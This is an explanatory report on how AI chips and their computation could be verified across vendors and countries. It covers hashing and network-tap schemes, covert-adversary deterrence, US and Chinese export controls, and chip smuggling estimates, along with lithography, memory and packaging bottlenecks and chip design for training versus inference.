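# Verifying AI computation across different chips, vendors and countries

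## What it means for different AI chips to be verifiable to one another

Verifying AI computation means having an outside party check claims about the hardware that runs an AI system and about what that hardware computed. A cloud customer may want such checks before paying for a service, a regulator before licensing one, and a government before relying on a rival's promise under a treaty. Most AI computation runs on accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic. NVIDIA sells the best-known accelerators, and AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and others design their own. These chips have different internal designs and run different software, and their makers answer to different governments. A check that works on one maker's chips may therefore fail or provide little assurance on another's.

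Suppose a developer trains a language model on NVIDIA chips. A company in a second country downloads the model, runs it on Huawei chips, and tells the national regulator that this is the model the regulator approved. The company is invented, but the elements of the case exist. The Chinese developer DeepSeek publishes downloadable models, and Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* presents evidence that one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, came from NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. DeepSeek now serves a later version, V4.1 Flash, on Huawei's Ascend 950, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Huawei began selling access to Ascend 950 clusters outside China on 30 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets*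 (2026). In September, Malaysia was considering an older Ascend chip for a national AI cloud worth about $494 million but had not announced a supplier, according to Wang's *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (2026).

The regulator can immediately download the same model, put the same questions to its own copy and to the company's service, and compare the answers. This would expose a crude substitution, but not a company that recognises the regulator's questions and sends only those to the approved model. The regulator would also be unsure how to interpret small differences between the answers.

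### From the model file to the answer

A language model is mostly a very large set of numbers, called weights. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion of them, according to *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026), an engineering study that ran the model on AMD accelerators. In training, the developer's chips adjust the weights repeatedly until the model does well on examples. In inference, the weights stay fixed and the chips use them to compute an answer to each request.

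AI chips run a model through several layers of software, most of which are specific to one maker's chips. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes these layers for Huawei's chips. A serving program collects and schedules requests from many users. It relies on PyTorch, a programming framework common to most makers' chips, which breaks the model into operations such as matrix multiplications. An adapter passes each operation to CANN, which the South China Morning Post describes as Huawei's equivalent of NVIDIA's CUDA software. CANN then supplies a kernel, a small program that carries out the operation on the chip. NVIDIA machines also use PyTorch, but nearly all the software beneath it is different. The serving layer differs too, because the plug-in that runs vLLM, a widely used serving program, on Huawei's Ascend chips replaces substantial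 parts of the original code.

A regulator who examined the model on NVIDIA hardware has thus examined a different program from the one the company runs, even if the weights are the same. The weights may also change, because hardware that can serve an approved model can also train it into a different one. James (2026) reports in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips did post-training, a further round of training on a finished model, which could adjust every weight.

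### Claims, commitments and signatures

In work on verification, the prover owns the hardware and makes claims about its use, and the verifier checks those claims. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) distinguishes unilateral verification, such as satellite imagery and intelligence work, from cooperative verification, in which the prover tries to show that it is complying. Satellite images can show where a data centre is but not what its chips are computing, so checking compliance with rules about computation depends on cooperation. In a treaty between equals, each state is both prover and verifier.

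Nearly every scheme uses two cryptographic tools. The first is the hash, a short string that a public procedure computes from data of any length. The same data always give the same hash, changing a single bit gives an unrelated one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. A prover who hands over the hash of a large model file therefore commits to that file without revealing anything useful about its contents. If the prover later presents a different file, the verifier will notice that its hash doesn't match.

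To sign statements digitally, a signer keeps one key secret and publishes a matching one. Only the secret key can produce a valid signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. A valid signature shows which key signed a statement and that nobody has altered the statement since, but it is not evidence that the statement is true.

The regulator records the hash of the model it approved, and the company produces a file with the same hash and signs a declaration that its service uses this file. This shows that the company has the approved model and gives the regulator a declaration it can use against the company later, but it does not connect the file to the answers customers receive. Changing chips can also change the hash, because accelerators handle different number formats. An engineer may have to convert the weights before loading them on Huawei hardware, and the converted file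 has a different hash even when the model gives nearly the same answers.

Commitments are more useful when the prover must make them before it knows what the verifier will examine. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a link, on every cable between a cluster and the outside world. The taps hash everything that passes. An auditor can later pick a hash and demand the data behind it, which go to a protected facility for checking. In the company's case, the hashes would fix a record of the questions that came in and the answers that went out, and the regulator could choose afterwards which to test.

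### Plurality and fragmentation

Ashiba Research's *One Env*, an essay for Earth Day 2026, distinguishes two possible outcomes for a world with many kinds of AI hardware. Under plurality, the different kinds are legible to one another, meaning that people and institutions using one kind can establish what a system of another kind is and what it computed. Under fragmentation, each kind has its own standard of correctness and is opaque to outsiders, and nobody can reconcile the decisions from different systems. The essay applies these terms to compute substrates, meaning an accelerator together with the software that makes it run AI models.

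Ashiba Research sells checks of this kind. Its *Kernel Contracts Engagements* lists a two-week diagnosis of numerical errors in a customer's machines, an annual monitoring service, and reports certifying that a vendor's chip computes within its declared error limits. The company therefore has a commercial interest in the conclusion that the future of AI hardware depends on verification. That is no reason to dismiss the distinction, but the essay treats three claims as one when each needs separate support.

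The essay claims that the variety of chips is permanent ("heterogeneity is the terminal state") because geopolitics and physics both push towards many kinds of chip in many jurisdictions. This is a forecast, and the essay gives no figures to support it. It describes a model that is trained on NVIDIA chips and moves to AMD, Amazon and Groq chips at later stages, but it names no model that has done this. DeepSeek's models are a better-documented example. TechNode reports that the code DeepSeek released in December 2026 supports both Ascend and Blackwell chips. Governments' export controls give Chinese developers a reason to keep both options open. The case for verification holds even if the variety doesn't last, because an agreement signed this year has to work on the chips already in data centres.

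The essay is right that a variety of chips is opaque without verification, but two cases show that the variety contributes less to the opacity than this wording suggests.

Two rival states could fill their data centres with identical accelerators and still be unable to verify each other's computation if neither admits any checks. The case of DeepSeek V4 shows how little owning the same chip reveals by itself. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used Ascend processors to train the model, but Unemployment Labs later found traces of Blackwell in the published weights. A model's weights begin as random values, and some trace of these survives training. Unemployment Labs recovered these traces, searched for the hardware configuration that reproduces them, and confirmed the match for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on physical Blackwell chips. It says the match identifies how the weights were created,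 and suggests but does not prove that Blackwell also did the training. DeepSeek may have used both makers' chips at different stages, in which case both reports could be right. Owning the same chip helped the investigators test their hypothesis, but it did not let them observe DeepSeek's data centres, and they would have had nothing to examine if DeepSeek had kept its weights private.

In the second case, the chips differ but their results are still comparable. *Kernel Contracts* (Veit 2026), an Ashiba Research paper, reports an experiment in which Wen and colleagues ran 87,840 model variants on accelerators from five makers and compared the outputs with those of an NVIDIA H200. The outputs agreed for 99.8% of the models on AMD's chip, 99.6% on Intel's, 94.9% on Huawei's Ascend 910B and 85.9% on Apple's. The team also traced disagreements to 13 faulty operations on the Huawei chip and one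 on the NVIDIA reference chip. Using different makers' chips made checking easier here, because one chip can reveal errors in another. However, the researchers controlled all five machines and nobody had a reason to cheat, so the experiment shows that results from different chips are comparable, but not that a distrustful government could rely on the comparison.

How opaque a chip's computation is depends mainly on whether its owner allows checks and whether the results can be compared. Using different chips makes comparison harder, but an owner can refuse access to a chip of any kind.

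The remaining claim is that verification makes varied hardware legible. The essay says that plurality "requires" verification, which makes verification necessary but leaves open whether it is sufficient. Ashiba Research's product tests kernels against a written specification of what they should compute. A kernel can pass every such test and still be used to run a model that nobody approved. The essay describes kernel checks as one of several pieces, others of which must come from standards bodies, audits and public institutions. How soon all the pieces could be in place is a matter of judgement. Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation today, but could after about five years of serious effort.

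### Six questions for a verification system

A complete system has to answer six narrow questions, because asking the company with the Huawei chips "Is it verified?" is too broad.

1. Which chip is it? The company says Ascend 950. A signed statement from the device can support this, but the signing key usually comes from the manufacturer, and a foreign regulator may not trust the manufacturer.
2. Where is it? A cloud customer sees only a network connection, and the chips at the other end may stand in a country whose laws or treaty obligations differ.
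3. How much did it compute? The cluster may do exactly the work of serving customers, or it may also train an undeclared model in the background.
4. What did it compute? The regulator wants to know whether the approved weights produced these particular answers.
5. Was that allowed? Somebody has to have settled beforehand whether approval of the original weights covers a converted copy, or one that has gone through more training.
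6. Who decides when a check fails? If the regulator's answers differ from the company's, the company will blame rounding and the regulator may suspect another model.

Answering one of these questions rarely answers the next. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) shows this for the amount of computing. In its model, the verifier reads a trustworthy electricity meter, while the prover controls everything else, including the workload, the number formats and the chips' clock speeds. The verifier tries to tell whether the power leaves room for undeclared work. The analysis has to assume that the declared work ran, because a meter cannot confirm it. A regulator with a perfect meter would still need another way to learn which model the company had served.

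Hardware differences cause the most difficulty when a verifier tries to work out what a chip computed. The natural method is to repeat the computation, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that a verifier may fail to reproduce even an honest prover's work, because large AI programs depend on the specific hardware product and its random behaviour. Governments also have to agree on what the rules permit and who decides disputes, since measurement can't settle either question.

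### An adversary with something to lose

How reliable verification must be depends on the party being inspected. *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (2023) summarises the kinds of party that cryptographers distinguish. A semi-honest party follows the procedure but tries to learn more than it should from what it sees. A malicious party breaks the procedure in any way that helps it. A covert adversary can do everything a malicious party can, but it fears detection, so a system only needs to catch it often enough to deter it. Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell introduced the idea of a covert adversary, and *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) applies it to rival states that have agreed to restrain AI development. Each state would cheat if it found a gap in the monitoring, but complies as long as the monitoring is likely to expose a false claim.

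Such a party is easier to deter than an open attacker. Suppose the prover gains *g* if its cheating goes unnoticed and loses *L* if it is caught, and the verifier catches it with probability *p*. The prover gains on average only if (1 − *p*)*g* is greater than *pL*, so the verifier deters cheating once *p* exceeds *g*/(*g* + *L*). The verifier can then check only a random sample. *Efficiency Optimizations on Yao's Garbled Circuits and Their Practical Applications* (2017) gives one detection in ten as a rate that may be good enough. By the formula, that rate deters a single act of cheating only if the loss is more than nine times the gain. This is plausible for a cloud company that would forfeit its licence, but much less so for a state that expects a decisive military advantage. If each act of cheating has an independent one-in-ten chance of detection, a prover that cheats seven times is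 more likely than not to be caught at least once, and one that cheats 22 times has a chance of about 90% of being caught.

No realistic rate of sampling will deter an open attacker, such as a government that has already decided to leave an agreement, because it loses little by exposure and *L* is close to zero. The other parties would have to physically prevent the forbidden computation or settle for early warning.

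The calculation also assumes that cheating will be detected clearly enough to trigger the penalty. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* points out that honest runs of the same model can differ by small rounding errors, and that a cheating prover can claim its discrepancy is one of these. Honest discrepancies are usually larger when the verifier repeats the work on another maker's chip, which makes the excuse more believable. A covert adversary will try to cheat within whatever difference the two sides have agreed to tolerate.

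## How governments are dividing the supply of AI chips

Since 19 November 2026, companies in Malaysia have needed a US licence to buy NVIDIA's advanced AI chips, unless they or their parent companies are headquartered in the United States. Eleven days after the rule took effect, Huawei began selling access to its newest chips outside China. Buyers now have to consider which government could stop a delivery, as well as price and performance.

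An AI service needs chipmaking tools, fast memory, finished accelerators or rented access to them, software, and a model. A single government can nearly cut off the supply of some of these, but it needs allies to cut off others, and no government can recall a model that is already public.

### What Washington and Beijing say they want

The US Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, says its November rule should stop buyers from getting around limits on chips by renting the same chips in third countries (press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The bureau also promises in the release to promote American technology worldwide. This conflicts with the first aim whenever a customer in a third country might pass chips or computing time on to China.

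Senators of both parties raised national security when they questioned NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 3 December. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records that the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, opened by saying that national security "was jeopardized". The senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of endangering it for profit and asked why the government had allowed this.

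When Congress took up three new export bills in July, Beijing described American controls as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Beijing also restricts imports of some chips that Washington is willing to sell, because it wants to depend less on American technology. These positions are compatible, since a buyer who thinks the seller may stop deliveries at any time has good reason to build up another supplier.

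### Tools, foundries and memory

Advanced chipmaking depends on lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. A September 2026 commentary in Caixin Global argues that neither the United States nor China can build advanced chips without European lithography, which comes from the Dutch company ASML. The United States therefore relies largely on the Dutch government to block sales to China. The Match Act, one of the three bills in Congress, deals with chipmaking tools. Blocking sales will no longer work if China learns to make advanced lithography machines itself.

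A foundry uses such machines to make chips to a designer's plans. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). American law applies to TSMC through the foreign direct product rule, which requires an American licence for certain foreign goods that depend on American technology. Foundries must also presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip if its designer lacks American approval, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The November rule narrows the ways to rebut that presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company has its headquarters.

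Accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of it, so cutting China off completely requires South Korea's cooperation. Memory may limit China more than chip design does. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as NVIDIA in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei has no access to foreign memory.

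### Selling finished chips to China

The United States has its strongest hold over finished accelerators, because American companies design most of them. In 2022 it began requiring licences to export the most powerful AI chips to China. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that President Trump partly reversed this policy in December 2025, when he said that NVIDIA could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. The offer did not include NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which are one generation ahead of the H200. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began to review applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case. Applicants must show that the exports will not reduce the semiconductor capacity available to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components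 documentation*.

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing then held back most of the chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so they do not explain the delay. On 17 November NVIDIA said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China and had no current plans to resume. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of them there in the previous quarter.

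Other rules depend on who owns the buyer. On 31 May the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that sales of Blackwell-class chips need a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, even if the buyer itself is in another country. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes a possible 18-month gap in which Chinese firms may have bought such chips without licences through foreign subsidiaries, though Trump administration officials disputed that the gap existed.

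The November rule added licence requirements for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk that buyers there would pass chips on. Trade records give some support for this concern about Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

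Congress may soon reduce the government's discretion over sales to China. On 3 December Scott agreed to attach the three export bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Another, the Chip Security Act, concerns tracking chips after export. None of the three had become law by 4 December.

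### Renting chips in another country

A Chinese company can use NVIDIA chips without owning them by renting computing time from a data centre abroad. The November rule requires a supplier to get a licence for covered chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers later.

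The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An NVIDIA H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its rating is about 15,800. The threshold is therefore equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, a small cluster by current standards. Several Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s, which have the same rating as H100s, so each company's chips would total about 13 times the threshold.

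The rule counts facilities that share resources as one network, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several sites. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". To comply, an operator has to know who ultimately owns each customer and how much computing power that customer receives. The government relies mainly on the operator's own records for this information.

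The US government can impose these terms on any data centre that relies on American chips, but it has much less leverage over one that uses Huawei equipment.

### China's replacement chips

China's import limits push demand towards domestic suppliers, the largest of which is Huawei. *2026 Global GPU Chip Landscape*, by Architects' Tech Alliance, puts domestic chips at more than 60% of the market in 2026, Huawei at 44% and NVIDIA at about 8%. These figures appear to cover only China, and they come from a repost on a developers' site, so they are a rough guide at best.

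Huawei leads the Chinese market but is estimated to produce less than 4% as much computing power as NVIDIA. It can lead with so little because limits on foreign chips have shrunk that market. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses Ascend chips, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI also estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply. China therefore still depends on foreign suppliers further up the chain, even where it has replaced NVIDIA's chips.

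### Coalitions and national programmes

In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition meant to secure supplies of critical minerals, semiconductors and AI infrastructure among its members. In July 2026 China gathered 29 countries in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it promotes mainly to developing countries. Caixin Global reports that the US government has warned signatories of a related American statement on AI that they cannot belong to both, though it does not describe either as a settled bloc.

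Membership of the Pax Silica coalition does not guarantee a country a supply of chips. In May the Trump administration assured Singapore, a founding member, that membership did not mean choosing between the United States and China, but in August Singapore received a letter telling it to choose. In November it appeared among the five countries that need licences for advanced chips.

In June 2026, the European Union signed the Pax Silica declaration and proposed a package of technology laws, including the Cloud and AI Development Act, meant to make Europe less dependent on others. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that European AI data centres will grow from around 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 gigawatts in 2031, when France would have 37% of the total. The forecast assumes that developers will build most of the projects they have announced. More data centres alone would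 not make Europe independent, because American companies design the leading accelerators and a Taiwanese foundry makes them.

Plans in the Gulf are larger. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* lists computing power equal to 23.1 million H100s for the United Arab Emirates, 7.2 million for Saudi Arabia and 1.2 million for India. Stanford HAI puts the world's capacity at 17.1 million, so the list must include planned sites and can indicate only ambition. Both Gulf states are also among the countries that need American licences for advanced chips. In April Epoch AI warned that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, after the outbreak of war in Iran, could disrupt Gulf investment in AI. The Indian government's more modest IndiaAI Mission offers researchers and start-ups subsidised access to accelerators that private companies operate.

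### Who has the computing power

Analysts usually express AI computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100s that would provide the same performance. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, with NVIDIA accounting for over 60%. Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, and Huawei has a small but growing share. The total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

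Vendor shares are estimates because most companies don't publish how many chips they sell. To estimate NVIDIA's and AMD's sales, Epoch AI starts from reported revenue and divides it among chip models. NVIDIA discloses the most, and many of the other figures are quite uncertain.

The best current estimate by country also comes from Epoch AI, which used customs records and domestic production figures to trace where chips went. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. In Epoch AI's older estimate, for May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters and China 15%. That estimate counted known computing clusters, and the data covered only 10–20% of the world total, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which describes the method. The drop in China's share from 15% to 10% may therefore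 reflect the change of method more than a real decline.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but a company can put its data centres in other countries. Epoch AI (2026) assigns every Huawei Ascend chip to Chinese customers because it found no evidence of significant sales abroad. It made that assumption in April and may need to revise it if Huawei sells more abroad.

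Smuggling makes China's share especially uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that China received between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of smuggled chips through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of all China's computing power. Epoch AI made one estimate from allegations that chips left legitimate supply chains, corrected for false reports and missed cases, and another from the volumes that sellers of smuggled chips handle inside China. The two estimates should agree because every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, and they do overlap substantially.

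Going by the median, China has about 1.3 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own production. Adding the low, middle and high estimates of smuggling and dividing by Stanford HAI's world total gives China a share of about 9%, 12% or 17%. This calculation is rough because the two sources may not count the same chips at the same date, but the uncertainty about smuggling alone changes the result by about 8 percentage points, or two-thirds of the middle estimate.

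### Do software and models divide too?

The Caixin Global commentary predicts that hardware will split into two separate systems while software and models continue to cross borders. It argues that governments can count and stop chips, but nobody can recall model weights once they are published. A developer can also train a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers, a process called distillation that leaves almost no trace. The commentary considers this partial split the worst combination because both sides pay for duplicate infrastructure and neither gets the security it wants.

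The evidence supports the argument best for models. Chinese models with public weights already run all over the world, and engineers have run DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD's accelerators as well as NVIDIA's. The United States has also abandoned export controls on certain model weights. A January 2025 rule would have imposed them, but the government announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and the November rule formally removed them. Models that a developer keeps private are easier to withhold, and one leading American developer briefly cut off access this year. Distillation can carry some of a private model's abilities abroad, but it produces a model with different weights, so a regulator's approval of the original would not apply to it.

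Chips, however, are harder to count and stop than commentators suggest. If smuggled chips make up a third of China's computing power, hardware is getting past border controls too. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from CSET at Georgetown University, calls the diversion of chips to China indisputable but says that nobody knows its exact volume.

The argument is weakest where it treats software and models as a single layer. Frameworks such as PyTorch are open source, and no government could withdraw the copies already in use. But engineers tune each of the kernels beneath them to a particular chip's memory and arithmetic units. A model that uses kernels tuned for Nvidia's Blackwell runs more slowly or less reliably on Huawei's Ascend chips until someone writes good equivalents. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* finds growing interest in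 running models on Chinese chips and notes that the mismatch between model and hardware affects performance.

This part of the software can divide without a government ban, because kernel writers write for the chips people use, and researchers still mostly use NVIDIA. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counted 213 citations of Huawei's Ascend 910 in research papers in 2026, up from 137 the year before, compared with 472 for AMD's accelerators and 998 for Apple's chips. As Chinese developers move to Ascend, they will accumulate kernels for it and experience with those kernels' errors, little of which will help anyone working on NVIDIA hardware.

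### Fewer suppliers in common and less disclosure

When countries buy AI chips from the same supplier, a verifier can start with that supplier's records. NVIDIA knows roughly how many chips it has sold and to whom, and TSMC knows how many it has made. Those records don't include the chips that China designs and makes for itself. To count those, outsiders have to rely on the manufacturer's word or on evidence such as satellite images and trade statistics.

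Tools for checking chips are dividing in the same way. NVIDIA now requires certain cloud providers outside the United States to use a program that confirms the identity and location of its chips, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). The results are meant for audits by the US Bureau of Industry and Security. Chinese companies have little reason to accept a tool that serves an American enforcement agency, and American regulators would be just as wary of a Huawei tool that served the Chinese government.

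Export controls also give companies a reason to hide what hardware they use. Hugging Face found that AI developers already disclose little about it, and a Federal Reserve (2026) note treats its figures for China as lower bounds, partly because of the "broader opacity" of Chinese data. A developer that trained a model on smuggled Blackwell chips would expose its suppliers by saying so. Cloud operators have a similar but weaker reason for secrecy, because applying for a licence by February means admitting that they already serve Chinese customers on a large scale.

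Smuggled chips would complicate even an agreement that both governments wanted to keep. It would probably begin with each side declaring its accelerators. If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, an honest Chinese declaration would include hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips, and their serial numbers could lead American investigators to the people who supplied them. China would therefore have a reason to leave these chips out even if it meant to respect every limit on their use. A verifier who found them could not easily tell whether China was protecting its suppliers or trying to cheat.

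## How physics and production costs shape AI hardware

Production costs have left only a handful of companies able to make the best AI chips, even without government limits on who may buy them. Having so few manufacturers makes chips easier for a verifier to count, but other physical limits make verification harder. Slow memory gives companies a reason to build different chips for different parts of the work, which makes results harder to compare. Electricity shortages lead companies to spread training across several sites, which are harder to inspect.

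### Why so few companies make the parts

Lithography machines print finer circuits with shorter wavelengths of light. Deep ultraviolet machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The best of them, called immersion machines, sharpen the image with a thin layer of liquid over the silicon. Chipmakers can reach the 7-nanometre generation with these machines by exposing the same layer several times. Beyond that generation, the repeated exposures cost too much and spoil too many chips (TrendForce, 2025), so manufacturers use extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only ASML supplies extreme ultraviolet machines, which cost more than $200 million each (TNW, *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*). In October ASML warned that its planned output would not fully meet demand in 2027 and 2028 (Euronews, *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep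 up with AI demand*, 2026).

China is trying to build both immersion and extreme ultraviolet machines. A state-owned company plans to make five immersion machines this year and 20 in 2027, while ASML shipped 131 in 2025, according to Sterling's *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*. A Chinese extreme ultraviolet prototype generates the right light but had not printed any chips by this summer. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* adds that a group in Harbin has reached about 100 watts of such light, compared with roughly 600 watts in ASML's production machines. Beijing wants chips from the prototype by 2028. Analysts at the bank UBS expect no viable Chinese alternative within a decade, but they based this on patents, which may reveal little about a secret programme.

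A company that owns the right machines still has to learn to make chips with few defects. In the simplest model, the share of chips that work is *e*^(−*DA*), where *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre and *A* is the chip's area. A large AI chip covers about 8 square centimetres. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a factory gets about 45 working chips out of every 100, and with 0.2 it gets about 20. Manufacturers can still use some faulty chips by switching off the damaged parts, so the real difference is smaller. But each working chip still costs an inexperienced factory much more to make, and factories gain experience mainly by producing in volume, which helps the market leader stay ahead. TSMC had a record 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), and Epoch AI puts its share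 of the most advanced production at about 90%.

Lithography also limits the size of a chip, because current machines can expose only about 8.6 square centimetres at a time. Designers get around this by joining several pieces of silicon in one package. In TSMC's CoWoS method, the processor and stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, which provides far more connections than an ordinary circuit board. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies this packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC's capacity grew from at most 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to at least 65,000 a month at the end of 2025. TrendForce expects 120,000 to 140,000 by the end of 2026, according to techsoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*.

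As packaging became easier to get, memory became the main bottleneck. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix earned 50% of the revenue from high-bandwidth memory, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (박, 2026, *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*). Samsung may since have taken the lead. The research firm Bernstein used South Korean export statistics to estimate third-quarter revenue from this memory at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). Whichever company leads, a verifier has the same three suppliers to consult. Memory also accounts for a growing share of what an accelerator costs to make. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from 52% of component costs in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025 across the chips of four American designers.

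For a verifier counting AI chips, a memory maker's sales records are a much more direct guide than a foundry's total output. NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon together used only about 12% of the world's advanced processor production in 2025, because phones and personal computers also need advanced processors. But Epoch AI estimates that they used over 90% of the packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory.

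Such records can still miss stockpiles. Samsung shipped an estimated seven million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new American export controls closed that market. A verifier who looked only at current sales would overlook any accelerators built from that stock. Verifiers may also lose part of this advantage, because UBS expects China to make immersion machines in high volume within two to five years.

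### Why one chip design does not suit every task

An accelerator has to fetch numbers from memory before it can calculate with them, and arithmetic has sped up more than fetching has. NVIDIA's V100, from 2017, could perform 139 operations in the time it took to fetch one byte. The B200, released seven years later, can perform 312, according to *PAT* (2025).

The gap between a chip's arithmetic speed and its memory bandwidth matters most when the chip generates text. A language model produces one token, or fragment of a word, at a time, and the chip has to fetch the weights again for each one. A 16-bit weight occupies two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the chip does one operation per byte fetched. A B200 could do 312 operations in the time it takes to fetch a byte, so more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity is idle when it serves a single user.

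When the chip reads a prompt, all the tokens are available from the start. It can fetch a weight once and apply it to every token of a 2,000-token prompt, so it performs roughly 2,000 operations per byte fetched. Arithmetic then limits the speed, so faster memory would help little. Training is usually limited by arithmetic too, because the chips process whole passages at once.

Operators can use the idle capacity during text generation by serving many users together, so that each fetched weight is used for many answers. By the same calculation, about 312 simultaneous users would keep a B200's arithmetic units busy. However, the chip must store a key-value cache for each user, which holds intermediate results from earlier in the conversation. Users with different conversations can't share most of this cache, and it grows with the length of the conversation. Serving more users therefore doesn't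 remove the memory bottleneck. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that no single architecture dominates because the workload has conflicting hardware requirements.

Google builds separate chips for large-scale training (the TPU 8t) and inference (the TPU 8i) in the same generation. According to Tom's Hardware, the 8t can perform 12.6 quadrillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers and the 8i 10.1 quadrillion, but the 8i's memory is about a third larger and a third faster. Dividing arithmetic speed by memory speed gives about 1,930 operations per byte for the 8t and 1,170 for the 8i. If a model has 100 billion 8-bit weights and uses all of them for every token, one 8i could generate at most 86 tokens a second for a single user and one 8t at most 65, because the chip has to fetch all the weights from memory for each token.

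The TPU 8i also has 384 megabytes of on-chip memory, three times as much as the 8t. Google says in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that it chose this amount to suit the key-value caches of reasoning models. The networks differ too. Many current models are mixtures of experts, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks, often on different chips. ServeTheHome reports that Google cited the extra network traffic from these models as one reason it needed separate designs. The 8t's network connects each chip to its neighbours in a three-dimensional grid. According to NAND Research, a message in a comparable grid might need 16 hops to reach the most distant chip, and the 8i's Boardfly network reduces this to seven.

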